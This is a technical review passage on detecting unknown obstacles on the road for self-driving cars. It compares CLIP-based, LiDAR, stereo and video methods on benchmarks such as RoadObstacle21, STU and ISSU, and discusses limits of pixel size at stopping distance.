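CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. It converts an image and a phrase into vectors that point in similar directions when the two match. Most road methods use CLIP to recognise what is normal, because nobody can list every object that might fall onto the road. VL4AD, an earlier method, instead relies on a hand-made dictionary of concepts, and *SAFe* lists VL4AD's AUPRC on RoadObstacle21 as only 78.7%.

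VL-Anomaly, which He, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, appeared in March 2026. It replaces handwritten phrases with learned ones. For each of the 19 classes, the prompt consists of the class name and 16 vectors that training adjusts like any other weights. The network, a version of Mask2Anomaly, also learns to match its pixel features and masks to these prompts. It trains on COCO stand-ins as well. For each class k, the final score combines the network's confidence, the match between pixel and prompt, and CLIP's match between the whole image and the prompt:

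s = 1 − max over k of (0.7 · confidenceₖ + 0.2 · textₖ + 0.1 · imageₖ)

The last term is the same for every pixel in an image, so it can indicate that a street probably contains cars but not where they are.

The results depend strongly on the dataset. On RoadAnomaly21, the method raised AUPRC from the Mask2Anomaly baseline's 88.7% to 95.1% and cut FPR95 from 14.6% to 3.5%. He and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer false alarms on backgrounds such as sky and trees. On RoadObstacle21, which excludes those areas, the method did worse than its baseline, with an AUPRC of 91.0% against 93.3% and an FPR95 of 0.6% against 0.2%. On the Lost & Found validation images, AUPRC rose from 46.0% to 69.5%, but FPR95 also rose, from 4.4% to 8.4%. Using language apparently removed many false alarms but made the hardest obstacle pixels look more normal.

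*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, from July 2026, presents a method that needs no training beyond that of the original Mask2Former. It traces the outline of the mask from the query that specialises in road, then fills it in to form a polygon. Any gap in the mask within this polygon becomes a candidate anomaly. CLIP then compares a crop of each gap with 19 phrases, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If any phrase gets a probability above 0.8, the method treats the object as known. Otherwise, it gives the gap an anomaly score of 0.99.

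CLIP's probabilities come from a softmax over the phrases, so this check, like a closed-set network, can give an unknown object a high probability of belonging to a known class. Suppose the crop of a sofa has a similarity of 0.25 to the "car" phrase and 0.20 to each of the other 18. CLIP typically multiplies similarities by 100 before the softmax, which gives "car" a probability of 1 / (1 + 18e⁻⁵), or 0.89, so the method does not flag the sofa. The optional prompts for unknown objects, such as "an unexpected object on the road", can prevent this. If that phrase has a similarity of 0.26, the probability of "car" drops from 0.89 to 0.26 and the method flags the sofa.

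These prompts raised AUPRC on the Lost & Found validation images from 67.4% to 75.0%, compared with 17.2% for Maskomaly, on which the method builds. On the 30 validation images of RoadObstacle21, AUPRC was 93.2% with or without the prompts. The road check can't detect an object that the road mask covers completely, because the object leaves no gap to examine. An object at the edge of the road may leave a notch in the outline instead of a hole, so the polygon might exclude it. CLIP would probably accept a toy car as a car.

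Mu, Chen and Xu argue in *LARAD* (also July 2026) that neither texture nor language captures where things belong. A traffic cone is harmless beside the road but dangerous in the lane. Their method uses no text. To make training images, they cut objects out of Cityscapes backgrounds, pasted them onto the road and removed implausible results by hand, which left more than 6,000 images. The pasted objects were photographed with the same camera as the rest of the scene and in similar lighting, so their position is a better clue than their texture.

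LARAD adds a small branch to a frozen segmentation network with a DINOv2 encoder. The branch's queries attend only to patches where the network's best class score is below 0.9, and another layer relates each patch to its neighbours. The queries therefore skip an obstacle if the network labels it as road with a higher score. LARAD trains on repositioned objects as well as more conventional synthetic obstacles, including COCO objects. Adding the repositioned objects raised AUPRC on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%, so they helped but weren't the main reason for the method's success.

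| Method | RoadObstacle21 AUPRC | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | Lost & Found AUPRC | Lost & Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Anomaly | 91.0% | 0.6% | 69.5% | 8.4% |
| CLIP with road polygon | 93.2% (validation) | 0.4% (validation) | 75.0% | 11.2% |
| LARAD | 90.6% | 0.07% | 77.8% | 11.6% |

All three have a high FPR95 on Lost & Found, where many obstacles are small. Mu and colleagues expected this for LARAD, because a tiny, isolated object provides little information about the layout around it. They also show false alarms on a carriage and on distant mountains, neither of which matched the training scenes.

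The same paper lists PixOOD's AUPRC on Lost & Found as 93.6%, more than twice the 40.6% reported in *SAFe*. The figures may differ because PixOOD can score a patch against "road" alone or against all 19 classes, and these two settings may produce very different results.

### Is the object still unknown?

Shoeb and colleagues ask whether an object used as a stand-in still counts as unknown after a model has trained on it. The same question applies to pretraining, because DINOv3 has probably processed many photographs of sofas, and CLIP has probably matched some of them to the word "sofa". This is particularly awkward for PixOOD. Vojíř and colleagues reject stand-ins because they build in assumptions about anomalies, but the encoder they chose may have learned from the same kinds of objects that appear in the test sets.

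However, the driving system has no class for a sofa. A sofa therefore remains unknown under the definition based on a model's list of classes, no matter how many sofas the encoder has processed. The detector still has to distinguish the sofa's features from those of the road.

Pretraining on images of potential obstacles doesn't solve that problem by itself. The ImageNet version of Swin-L was trained to classify objects including sofas, crates and many breeds of dog, but SAFe's flow reached an AUPRC of only 27.6% with that model's unadapted features.

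Pretrained features can nevertheless contain a lot of information about objects without a class. SAFe groups the unknown objects it finds by the similarity of their features. On the PANIC test set, the groups had a homogeneity of 92.4%, where 100% would mean that no group mixed two kinds of object. The encoder's features therefore distinguished many kinds of object that the system had no names for.

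The class-based definition is therefore reasonable for deciding what a car must detect. It is less useful for judging the evidence, because a high score may show only that a method can find objects of kinds included in its encoder's pretraining data. The RoadAnomaly21 photographs came from the web, so that data could also include some of the test images. A stricter test would use objects that are rare or absent in the pretraining data, such as a new kind of machine part, and compare how well methods detect them and familiar objects of the same size on the same roads.

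## What do LiDAR, stereo cameras and video add?

In a single camera image, a sofa on the road differs from the asphalt mainly in how it looks. A system that measures distances can also detect that the sofa rises 80 cm above the road, even if the system has no class for sofas. The survey *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) calls the ground a vehicle can cross without a collision "free space". Methods that look for free space often use depth from two cameras instead of learning what road looks like.

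Measuring shape and distance distinguishes some things that look alike to a single camera, such as a painting on the asphalt and a solid object, or a toy car 10 metres away and a real car 100 metres away. But a plastic bag may have the same shape as a rock, and a method that looks only for objects rising above the road would miss a deep hole.

### Height from two cameras

A stereo system matches each point in the left image with the same point in the right image. The horizontal shift between them, the disparity, is fB/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and Z the distance to the point. If nothing stood on the road, the line of sight past the top of an obstacle would continue to a more distant patch of asphalt with a smaller disparity. For an obstacle of height h and cameras at height H above a flat road, the difference is

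Δd = (fB / Z) · (h / H)

Two of the cameras from the sofa example, each with a focal length of about 2,300 pixels, could be mounted 25 cm apart and 1.2 metres above the road. At 100 metres, the disparity (the shift between the two images) of the sofa's top would differ from that of the road by 3.8 pixels, which is easy to measure. For a board 5 cm high, the difference would be 1.2 pixels at 20 metres but only 0.24 pixels at 100 metres, where the board would be just one pixel tall. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* puts the detection limit for very small obstacles at less than 40 metres with its cameras, about half the distance a car needs to stop from 120 km/h.

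Many stereo systems summarise the result as Stixels, upright rectangles standing on a model of the ground. Pinggera and colleagues found that such methods work best for medium-sized objects at close to medium range. They also depend on the ground model, and roads are rarely flat. If the system misjudges the slope of the road by 0.1 degrees, its estimate of the surface height at 100 metres is off by 17 cm, enough to make it miss a small box or detect one that isn't there.

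Stereo matching also needs visible detail. A smooth white surface has little to match, and a horizontal chain looks much the same when shifted sideways, so its disparity is ambiguous.

### Height from laser pulses

LiDAR sends out laser pulses and calculates distance from the time each echo takes to return. It provides its own light, so it works at night. Suppose a sensor 1.8 metres above a flat road aims a beam at the asphalt 60 metres ahead. At 50 metres, the beam is still 30 cm above the road, so an echo from that distance means something at least 30 cm high is in the way.

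LiDAR beams spread out with distance. With 128 beams spaced evenly over 45 degrees, neighbouring beams are 62 cm apart at 100 metres. If each beam takes a reading every 0.18 degrees, one or two rows of about six points land on the sofa, which covers more than 800 pixels in the camera image. At 50 metres, a box 15 cm high would fall between two beams about half the time.

An echo can also be too weak to register. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, use a standard formula for its intensity:

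i = ρ · max(0, −n · r) / d²

Here ρ is the share of light the surface reflects, n the direction the surface faces, r the direction of the beam and d the distance. By this formula, a black tyre that reflects 5% of the light returns as weak an echo at 100 metres as a white box that reflects 80% would at 400 metres. The formula assumes that a surface scatters light in all directions. Polished metal acts more like a mirror and may send the pulse away from the sensor, which then receives no echo, as when it points at open sky.

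Thin objects combine several of these problems. At 20 metres, the beams in this example are 12 cm apart, so the centre of a beam would hit a level chain 2 cm thick at only about one in six heights. Automated vehicles have driven into chains and gates.

### Points that the software throws away

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and records which ones contain LiDAR or stereo points. In principle, the car could avoid every occupied cell above the road. But spray, exhaust and dust also produce echoes, so a practical system has to filter its points, and the filter can discard correctly measured points from a real obstacle.

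One common filter removes the ground. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* that such filters are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. Another filter keeps only the points inside the boxes of recognised objects. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* that this often excludes unknown objects. Training can make this problem worse, because a detector may learn to suppress unlabelled objects in the training scenes.

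Their own network, OSIS, starts from an occupancy grid viewed from above. It gives each point an embedding and learns to make the embeddings similar for points on the same object. Points that match a known object or surface receive its label. The rest are grouped into unknown objects using a distance that combines position x and embedding φ:

d² = β‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + (1 − β)‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖²

Wong and colleagues tested OSIS on TOR4D, a private collection of North American driving scenes with 10,127 labelled unknown objects in its test set. OSIS found 71% of them, where an object counts as found if the prediction overlaps it enough. On Rare4D, a set of unusual scenes, it found 67%. False alarms don't lower the main score for unknown objects. TOR4D also has only four known classes (vehicle, pedestrian, motorbike and road), so many of its "unknown" objects are probably ordinary street furniture.

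### Lost cargo in LiDAR data

Nekrasov and colleagues' STU dataset is a stricter test because its obstacles don't appear in the training data. A car with a 128-beam LiDAR and eight cameras recorded 70 sequences with obstacles and two without. The validation set contains 1,960 scans and the test set 8,022. In 68 sequences, the researchers placed objects such as chairs, a computer monitor and a surfboard on quiet roads. The other two with obstacles show objects they came across in traffic, including a bucket on a highway.

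The annotators labelled obstacles up to 150 metres away, but the evaluation stops at 50 metres because the main training dataset has no labels beyond that. It also excludes objects with fewer than five LiDAR points. It would therefore leave out the sofa at 100 metres and the smallest and darkest objects, which return few points or none.

Unknown objects make up an even smaller share of LiDAR points than of camera pixels. The validation scans contain about 194 million points, of which 87,499 (0.045%) lie on obstacles, or 45 points in a typical scan of 99,000.

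Methods developed for camera images did badly on the LiDAR test set. The maximum logit had an AP of 1.0%, RbA 0.8% and an ensemble of three networks 5.2%. In one scan, the network labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high confidence. LiDAR had measured the chair, but the network could only assign labels from its fixed list of classes, so better distance data alone didn't solve the closed-set problem.

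### Short vectors for strange points

Mosco and colleagues designed LIDO to make unfamiliar points stand out without training on any unknown objects. One part of the network learns a typical feature vector for each known class and checks how well a point matches the nearest one. Another part learns to give every known point a long feature vector. If an unknown object activates few of the learned features, its vector should stay short:

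s = max(0, 1 − ‖f‖² / r)

With a threshold r of 5, a road point with a squared length of 4.5 scores 0.1, and a chair point with a squared length of 1.5 scores 0.7. The approach deliberately uses the absence of familiar features that Dietterich and Guyer described.

The final score averages the two parts. On the STU validation set, the first part alone had an AP of 14.8% and the second 16.7%, but together they reached 27.5%, so they apparently make different mistakes. On the test set, LIDO's AP was 15.0%, about three times the ensemble's. In a speed test, LIDO took 38 milliseconds per scan, compared with 287 for the ensemble with its networks running in parallel.

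To test LIDO with other sensors, Mosco and colleagues inserted 3D models of objects into real scans. They kept only the points the LiDAR's beams would have hit, removed points hidden behind the object, and set the brightness with the intensity formula. Each dataset has one version with single objects on the road and another with several objects, some on pavements or in parking areas. The table shows the single-object results.

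| Mixed dataset | Scans | LiDAR beams | LIDO AP | Ensemble AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI-OoD | 4,071 | 64 | 10.6% | 6.2% |
| SemanticPOSS-OoD | 500 | 40 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| nuScenes-OoD | 6,019 | 32 | 6.8% | 18.3% |

The ensemble clearly outperformed LIDO on nuScenes-OoD, whose LiDAR has the fewest beams. LIDO's mean IoU on the known classes there was also 12 points lower than an ordinary network's. The typical vectors are probably less reliable with so few LiDAR points per scan.

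### Raising the road

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for NDP, a method trained on artificial bumps. The training procedure picks a patch of road in a real scan, generates a smooth random pattern over it and lifts the points where the pattern is highest. The network learns to label the largest raised piece as unknown. Because the bumps don't resemble any particular object, the network learns something close to the geometric principle that whatever rises from the road may be an obstacle.

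NDP also gives each known class a second, "negative" logit. The anomaly score is

s = W · ln(Σ exp(all logits) / Σ exp(known-class logits))

If a chair point's exponentiated known-class logits sum to e⁵ and its exponentiated negative logits sum to e⁷, the logarithm is 2.1. For a road point with sums of e¹² and e², it is almost zero. The weight W, which is at least 1, comes from a small module that learns what the network's outputs usually look like for common and rare classes.

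NDP had an AP of 74.2% on the STU validation set. Training on void objects instead of bumps gave 2.1%, and removing the weight from the full method gave 58.7%, so the bumps seem to have mattered most. REL, an earlier method from *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), also trained on synthetic outliers but reached only 10.7%. The kind of outlier or the way of using it must therefore matter too.

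The object scores are less impressive. On the test set, NDP found 25.6% of the obstacles, slightly fewer than the maximum logit's 26.1%, but it raised far fewer false alarms. The published scores imply that for every 100 real obstacles, NDP reported about 38 false ones and the maximum logit about 2,300. An obstacle counts as found only if the overlap is at least 50%, so NDP may have partly detected many of the others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its outlines are imprecise.

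### Adding eight cameras

*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) adds STU's camera images to LIDO. It summarises the eight images as 896 feature vectors and divides the ground into cells 25 cm wide. Each cell that contains LiDAR points then uses attention to retrieve the image features most relevant to it. The usual way to combine the sensors is instead to calculate where each LiDAR point appears in the image, which requires precise calibration.

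The retrieved features may change a LiDAR point's own features only slightly:

‖Δf‖ ≤ 0.10 · ‖f‖

LIDO's scoring rule relies on features having a certain form, and large changes to them would break it. Without the limit on the size of these changes, AP fell from 35.7% to 18.4% and FPR95 rose from 10.6% to 77.8%.

| Method | Sensors | Validation AP | Validation FPR95 | Test AP | Test FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
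| Maximum logit | LiDAR | 2.0% | 68.8% | 1.0% | 81.5% |
| Ensemble | LiDAR | 6.9% | 37.3% | 5.2% | 58.1% |
| REL | LiDAR | 10.7% | 11.6% | – | – |
| LIDO | LiDAR | 27.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% | 34.3% |
| ReinSeg | LiDAR and 8 cameras | 35.7% | 10.6% | – | – |
| NDP | LiDAR | 74.2% | 1.4% | 61.3% | 3.3% |

Most of ReinSeg's drop in FPR95 came from retraining rather than from adding cameras. Before adding images, Zhang and colleagues retrained LIDO on scans from STU's own sensor, which cut FPR95 from 34.9% to 12.9% and raised AP to 30.0%. Adding the new layers without any images raised AP to 33.0%. Adding the images then raised AP by another 2.7 points and lowered FPR95 by one point.

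Even that gain isn't much larger than the effect of minor design choices, such as doubling the number of feature vectors per image, which lowered AP by 1.6 points. With all eight cameras blacked out, ReinSeg's AP was still at least six points above LIDO's. This shows that the system is robust to camera failure, as Zhang and colleagues say, but also how little it depends on its cameras.

Their comparison omits NDP, which uses LiDAR alone and has twice ReinSeg's AP. At 95% recall, ReinSeg would wrongly flag about 10,500 points per scan to find 42 obstacle points, while NDP would wrongly flag about 1,400. So far on STU, training has made far more difference than adding a second kind of sensor. It is unclear whether cameras would also improve NDP.

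### Stereo without naming the object

Recent stereo methods also use neural networks. Mu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *DDStereo*, combine two detectors that work from a shared set of queries. One uses the left image to recognise cars, pedestrians and cyclists and estimate their size. The other uses only features computed from disparity and estimates whether any object is present. The anomaly score is the difference:

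s = P(object) − max P(known class)

If the disparity branch gives a rhinoceros a 90% chance of being an object and the most likely known class gets 20%, the score is 0.7. For a car with values of 95% and 90%, the score is 0.05.

The test dataset, AR-OoD, consists of stereo images with objects edited into them. Training includes 47 kinds of object, and the test adds 58 new ones. DDStereo reached an AP of 99.1% for finding the new objects in the image and 78.1% for placing 3D boxes around them, with a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least 25%. It took 24 milliseconds per image pair, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 80 cm.

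The disparity branch is supposed to work for any object, but it still needed varied training data. With a tenth of the additional synthetic images, the 3D score fell to 54.7%. The evidence from real roads is also weaker, because Mu and colleagues show example detections on LostAndFound without calculating a score. The examples include a missed white obstacle and a false alarm on a roadside bin. They warn that the method is sensitive to changes in the cameras. This follows from the disparity formula, in which the same shift means a different distance if f or B changes.

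### Several frames instead of one

A car approaching the sofa records it many times. An alarm is more credible if the detector flags the same place in successive frames than if it does so only once, and an object missed at 100 metres may become visible at 80. But at 25 frames per second, the car travels 1.3 metres for every extra frame it waits.

*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) assembled four video benchmarks and tested 11 existing methods, nine for single images and two for video.

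| Video benchmark | Frames | Country |
|---|---|---|
| SOS | 1,004 | Germany |
| LostAndFound | 1,779 | Germany |
| LidarSOD | 2,421 | India |
| Apolloscape-Road-Obstacle | 12,480 | China |

The last set has 12 sequences from Apolloscape, a large driving dataset. They average more than 1,000 frames, far more than the sequences in the other sets. The obstacles are traffic cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins, so the set tests classes missing from Cityscapes more than lost cargo. In SOS and LostAndFound, Rai and colleagues removed obstacles smaller than 225 pixels. With the camera from the sofa example, this would exclude a 30 cm box more than 46 metres away.

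They also built two methods. The better one uses SAM 2, the predecessor of SAM 3. SAM 2 tracks objects through a video by keeping a memory of earlier frames. Its weights stay frozen, while a new output layer learns to produce one mask for each known class. Pixels that fit none of the masks get a high anomaly score.

### Measuring consistency

An existing measure, video consistency (VC), checks whether a method flags the same obstacle pixels in every frame of a clip. If A is the labelled obstacle region in each frame and Â the predicted one,

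VC = |(Â₁ ∩ … ∩ Â_T) ∩ (A₁ ∩ … ∩ A_T)| / |A₁ ∩ … ∩ A_T|

A method that flagged the whole image in every frame would get a perfect score. Rai and colleagues therefore calculate VC for the background as well and take the harmonic mean:

VC* = 2 · VC_obstacle · VC_background / (VC_obstacle + VC_background)

Flagging every pixel now gives a score of zero, because every background pixel is then misclassified. But smaller false alarms lower the score only slightly, because there is so much background. In LostAndFound, obstacles cover about 0.7% of the pixels. A method that marked them perfectly but also flagged a false region five times as large would still have a VC* of 98%, although only one in six flagged pixels would be correct. The formula compares fixed image positions, so a small object that moves by more than its own width during the clip doesn't count.

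### Better pixels, worse objects

The table shows results on the LostAndFound videos.

| Method | Input | AUPRC | FPR95 | Component F1 | VC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | Single image | 10.4% | 36.1% | 44.3% | 52.1% |
| EAM | Single image | 7.3% | 93.3% | 46.7% | 49.3% |
| RbA | Single image | 43.0% | 94.4% | 7.5% | 36.5% |
| Mask2Former-Video | Video | 60.5% | 27.3% | 37.3% | 35.1% |
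| Class-conditioned SAM 2 | Video | 57.8% | 6.2% | 14.7% | 54.2% |

The SAM 2 method has by far the lowest FPR95, but at that threshold only about 10% of the flagged pixels would belong to an obstacle. Its component F1 is only 14.7%, less than a third of EAM's. Its regions also match the obstacles badly, with an average sIoU of 15%, against 46% for the maximum logit. The method seems to rank pixels well without producing usable outlines.

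RbA, which flags regions that fit no known class, does much worse here than in Shoeb and colleagues' survey, where its AUPRC on LostAndFound-NoKnown was 79.3%. The images differ, and Rai and colleagues adapted and retrained the methods they compared. The gap between RbA and SAM 2 may therefore be due as much to this version of RbA as to the use of video.

On the long Apolloscape videos, the SAM 2 method was the best of the five tested by most measures. Its FPR95 was 3.9%, and its VC* was 8.3%, against 1.9% for the next best method. Rai and colleagues conclude that video methods have the advantage on long sequences. But the SAM 2 method's AUPRC was only 2.1% and its component F1 only 0.5%, which are too low to be useful in a car.

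The experiments also don't show that using several frames caused the improvement, because SAM 2 has a stronger encoder than the image methods and the paper doesn't test it on single frames. In a separate test on SOS, AUPRC fell from 65.3% with two frames to 42.6% with four and 16.9% with eight, possibly because the SOS labels cover only every eighth frame. At 120 km/h, a car would travel about 75 metres over eight labelled frames, so little in the image would stay in the same place.

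Video also can't remove an error that persists. A shadow or a patch of repaired asphalt looks much the same in the next frame, so a detector that flags it once will probably flag it again.

### Errors the sensors share

Cameras and LiDAR fail for partly different reasons. Darkness affects a camera but not a laser, and a camera may easily see a black surface against snow even if the surface returns no laser echo. Combining the two should therefore catch some objects that one sensor alone would miss, but fewer if both tend to miss the same ones.

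If two sensors each miss 10% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 1% of the time. Suppose instead that one obstacle in ten is difficult, and that each sensor misses 80% of the difficult ones and 2.2% of the rest. Each sensor still misses 10% overall, but both miss the same obstacle 6.4% of the time, even if their misses are independent within each group.

The second case is probably more realistic for lost cargo. A strip of tyre on wet asphalt at night is low, dark and close in colour to the road, so it gives a camera little contrast and a LiDAR few echoes. A distant object fills few camera pixels and is hit by few LiDAR beams. A lorry ahead or the crest of a hill hides an obstacle from every sensor on the car, and heavy spray or snow can degrade them all. Stereo and video add even less independence than LiDAR, since they use the same kind of camera in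 the same light.

STU could help measure this overlap, because it has camera images and LiDAR scans of the same obstacles. But ReinSeg's results include no camera-only detector, and they are average scores, which don't show which objects each sensor missed. The evaluation's limits of 50 metres and five points also exclude many of the obstacles that would be hardest to detect with either sensor.

Software can create a shared failure even when the sensors work. If a car merges camera and LiDAR detections into one list and drops every object without a recognised class, it will ignore the sofa no matter how many sensors detected it.

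## Do benchmark scores carry over to a moving vehicle?

Methods now score so high on the older benchmarks that there is little room to measure further progress. SAFe leads on RoadObstacle21 with an AUPRC of 95.5%, only 0.4 points ahead of RbA, which dates from 2022. Shoeb and colleagues called the available benchmarks saturated in 2025 and attributed this partly to simple street scenes. Researchers have to record obstacles safely, so few test images show obstacles that are moving or partly hidden by traffic.

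High scores on still images, measured only within a marked-out road area, also do not show how well a detector works elsewhere in the image, with another camera, at motorway distances, or when it has only a few hundredths of a second to process each image.

### Scoring the whole image

The LostAndFound and RoadObstacle21 benchmarks count only errors on the road. De Martino and colleagues built a faster version of PixOOD, a method that compares image patches with prototypes of the known classes. They scored it on LostAndFound, first on the road only, as usual, and then on whole frames.

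| Encoder | Scored area | AUPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Road only | 87.5% | 1.8% |
| DINOv2 | Whole frame | 0.2% | 70.5% |
| DINOv3 | Road only | 78.9% | 14.6% |
| DINOv3 | Whole frame | 0.3% | 62.1% |

According to Chan and colleagues, road covers 15.3% of the pixels in this dataset and obstacles cover 0.12%. Random scores would therefore give an AUPRC of about 0.12% on whole frames, so 0.2% is nearly worthless. The threshold for 95% recall is the same in both tests because it depends only on the obstacle pixels, which do not change. This means the DINOv2 threshold that flags 1.8% of the road must also flag about 83% of the pixels that are neither road nor obstacle.

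This result depends on what the labels count as normal outside the road, and sources disagree about how completely LostAndFound is labelled. Pinggera and colleagues, who made the dataset, describe coarse labels for free space and fine ones for the obstacles on it. Zhao and colleagues write that buildings and roadside structures have no labels, while De Martino and colleagues write that all objects have complete pixel-level labels.

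A label file hosted by the German university DHBW Stuttgart may explain the confusion. In it, "unlabeled", "ego vehicle", "rectification border", "out of roi" and "background" all share the number 0. If an evaluation stops ignoring these pixels, it treats them all as normal. It then counts a false alarm when the detector flags the bonnet of the recording car or a bin on the pavement, even though the bin fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes.

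The missing labels make the result look worse than it should, but bins and benches could hardly fill 83% of the surroundings. The scoring may also contribute, because PixOOD can compare each patch with "road" alone, which suits a road-only test but would make almost every building look unknown. This is only a guess, since the formula that de Martino and colleagues give uses all 19 classes.

Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which has roadside labels, would have been a better choice for this test. *SAFe* reports an AUPRC of 40.6% and an FPR95 of 8.9% for PixOOD on that dataset's validation images. These results are poor, but far better than an AUPRC of 0.2% and an FPR95 of 70.5%.

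ISSU, the dataset of Indian roads, allows a cleaner check with more methods because its labels also cover the road's surroundings. The table shows results on the static test images for methods trained on ISSU. RbA and UNO were also trained on stand-ins.

| Method | AUPRC, road only | AUPRC, whole image | FPR95, road only | FPR95, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 93.1% | 20.3% | 4.3% | 39.4% |
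| SAFe | 95.8% | 58.8% | 1.5% | 17.7% |
| UNO | 94.0% | 71.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| RbA | 95.8% | 79.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

Every method does worse on the whole image, but PixOOD worsens far more than RbA. Laskar and colleagues think that pixel-by-pixel detectors flag many scattered pixels because they do not group pixels into objects, whereas UNO and RbA score whole regions. The larger number of normal pixels accounts for some of the fall in AUPRC but not for the rise in FPR95.

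De Martino and colleagues are therefore right that road-only scores are too optimistic for a car that processes the whole image. But the drop to 0.2% probably overstates the effect, and it applies to only one method.

A car could ignore alarms outside the road, since it mainly needs to know what is in its path. But it would then have to identify the road, and a mistake in that step can remove the obstacle along with the background, as happened with road inpainting.

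### New roads and another camera

ISSU also shows what happens when the roads or the camera change. The static test images come from the same sources as the Indian training images, while the video set has 1,140 labelled frames from 103 dashcam clips averaging 8.5 seconds. The methods below process each frame separately, so their results don't show whether tracking an object over time helps.

The table gives road-only results from *SAFe*, which reports the same values for the older methods as Laskar and colleagues.

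| Method | Training images | Static AUPRC | Static FPR95 | Video AUPRC | Video FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | ISSU | 94.0% | 1.2% | 56.1% | 92.3% |
| UNO | Cityscapes | 66.3% | 90.8% | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| RbA | ISSU | 95.8% | 1.7% | 57.2% | 33.7% |
| RbA | Cityscapes | 76.1% | 68.9% | 37.9% | 87.9% |
| PixOOD | ISSU | 93.1% | 4.3% | 83.1% | 10.1% |
| PixOOD | Cityscapes | 92.3% | 5.1% | 84.3% | 10.8% |
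| SAFe | ISSU | 95.8% | 1.5% | 87.4% | 4.4% |
| SAFe | Cityscapes | 93.8% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

UNO's FPR95 rises from 1.2% on the static images to 92.3% on the video frames, even when it is trained with Indian images. Both sets show Indian roads, so a change of country can't be the cause. Laskar and colleagues point to the camera, a consumer dashcam with lower image quality than the cameras that took the training images.

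Night, rain, fog or dawn also affect more of the video frames (about 24%) than of the static images (13%). Laskar and colleagues measured the effect of lighting on whole images, using methods trained on ISSU. On the static set, RbA's FPR95 was 3.4% in daylight and 74.4% in poor light. On the video frames, it was 23.0% even in daylight, which suggests that the camera matters too.

UNO can have an FPR95 of 92% and still detect most obstacles. Laskar and colleagues plotted recall against false alarms for UNO and RbA after training on Cityscapes. Both reached 80% recall while wrongly flagging at most 15% of normal pixels. Recall then stayed flat until the threshold was low enough to flag most of the image, because some objects had pixels that scored no higher than normal ones. The example images show these objects wholly or partly undetected.

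The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. On whole video frames, with Indian training images, PixOOD has a lower FPR95 than UNO (56.5% against 89.7%). But when each is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of normal pixels, UNO detects 84.8% of the unknown pixels and PixOOD 26.2%. UNO would be the better choice at that limit, although lowering its threshold would help little in detecting the objects it misses.

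The results of PixOOD and SAFe hardly change when Cityscapes replaces the Indian training images. This may be because both keep their large pretrained encoders frozen, whereas UNO and RbA adapt theirs to the training streets and perhaps also to the camera. Laskar and colleagues offer another explanation: roads look much alike in different countries, and pixel-by-pixel methods exploit this better. JSRNet, which works pixel by pixel but has no large pretrained encoder, gives some support to both explanations. With Indian training images, its FPR95 on the video frames was 26.5%, lower than UNO's and RbA's but well above PixOOD's.

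SAFe's advantage is largest on the road itself. On whole video frames, after training on Cityscapes, its AUPRC is 28.7% and its FPR95 is 20.4%. Finding complete objects is also hard. In a comparison by Laskar and colleagues that scored only the road area, the best component F1 was 75.0% on RoadObstacle21 but 31.1% on ISSU's video frames.

A detector could also adapt to unfamiliar conditions while the car is driving. Shoeb and colleagues describe ATTA, which uses general features of an image to judge whether it comes from a new domain and, if so, adapts the network before searching for unknown objects. This nearly doubles the running time, and ATTA's AUPRC on RoadObstacle21 is only 76.3%. Laskar and colleagues released almost 20,000 unlabelled video frames for research on this kind of adaptation.

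Newer datasets also separate the places used for training and testing. For DriveOSS, Yan and colleagues recorded scenes with unknown objects and scenes without them on routes that don't overlap, so a detector can't gain an advantage by learning the background at a particular location.

### How many pixels at stopping distance?

A car at speed v that starts braking after a delay t and slows at a constant rate a needs the distance

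d = v · t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) needs 111 metres to stop, assuming a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared. It covers 18 metres during the delay and 93 metres while braking. At 100 km/h, it needs 69 metres, 14 during the delay and 55 while braking. The delay has to cover taking the image, detecting the obstacle, deciding to brake and building up brake pressure.

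The width of an object in the image is its real width multiplied by the focal length and divided by the distance. A developer discussion on GitHub gives a focal length of about 2,262 pixels for Cityscapes, close to the 2,300 that Pinggera and colleagues report for their own camera. With the smaller value, a box 30 cm wide and high has these sizes:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Width in the image | Area | Share of a 14-pixel patch |
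|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 9.8 pixels | 97 pixels | 49% |
| 130 km/h | 111 m | 6.1 pixels | 37 pixels | 19% |

The last column assumes that the whole box lies within one DINOv2 patch. If the box crosses a patch boundary, each patch contains less of it. If a wet road halved the car's braking deceleration, the car would need 204 metres to stop from 130 km/h, and the box would be 3.3 pixels wide at that distance.

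An object smaller than a patch can still change the patch's features, so the detector may find it. But the change is weaker because most of the patch shows asphalt. De Martino and colleagues suspect that patch size is one reason DINOv3, which uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, did worse than DINOv2 on LostAndFound.

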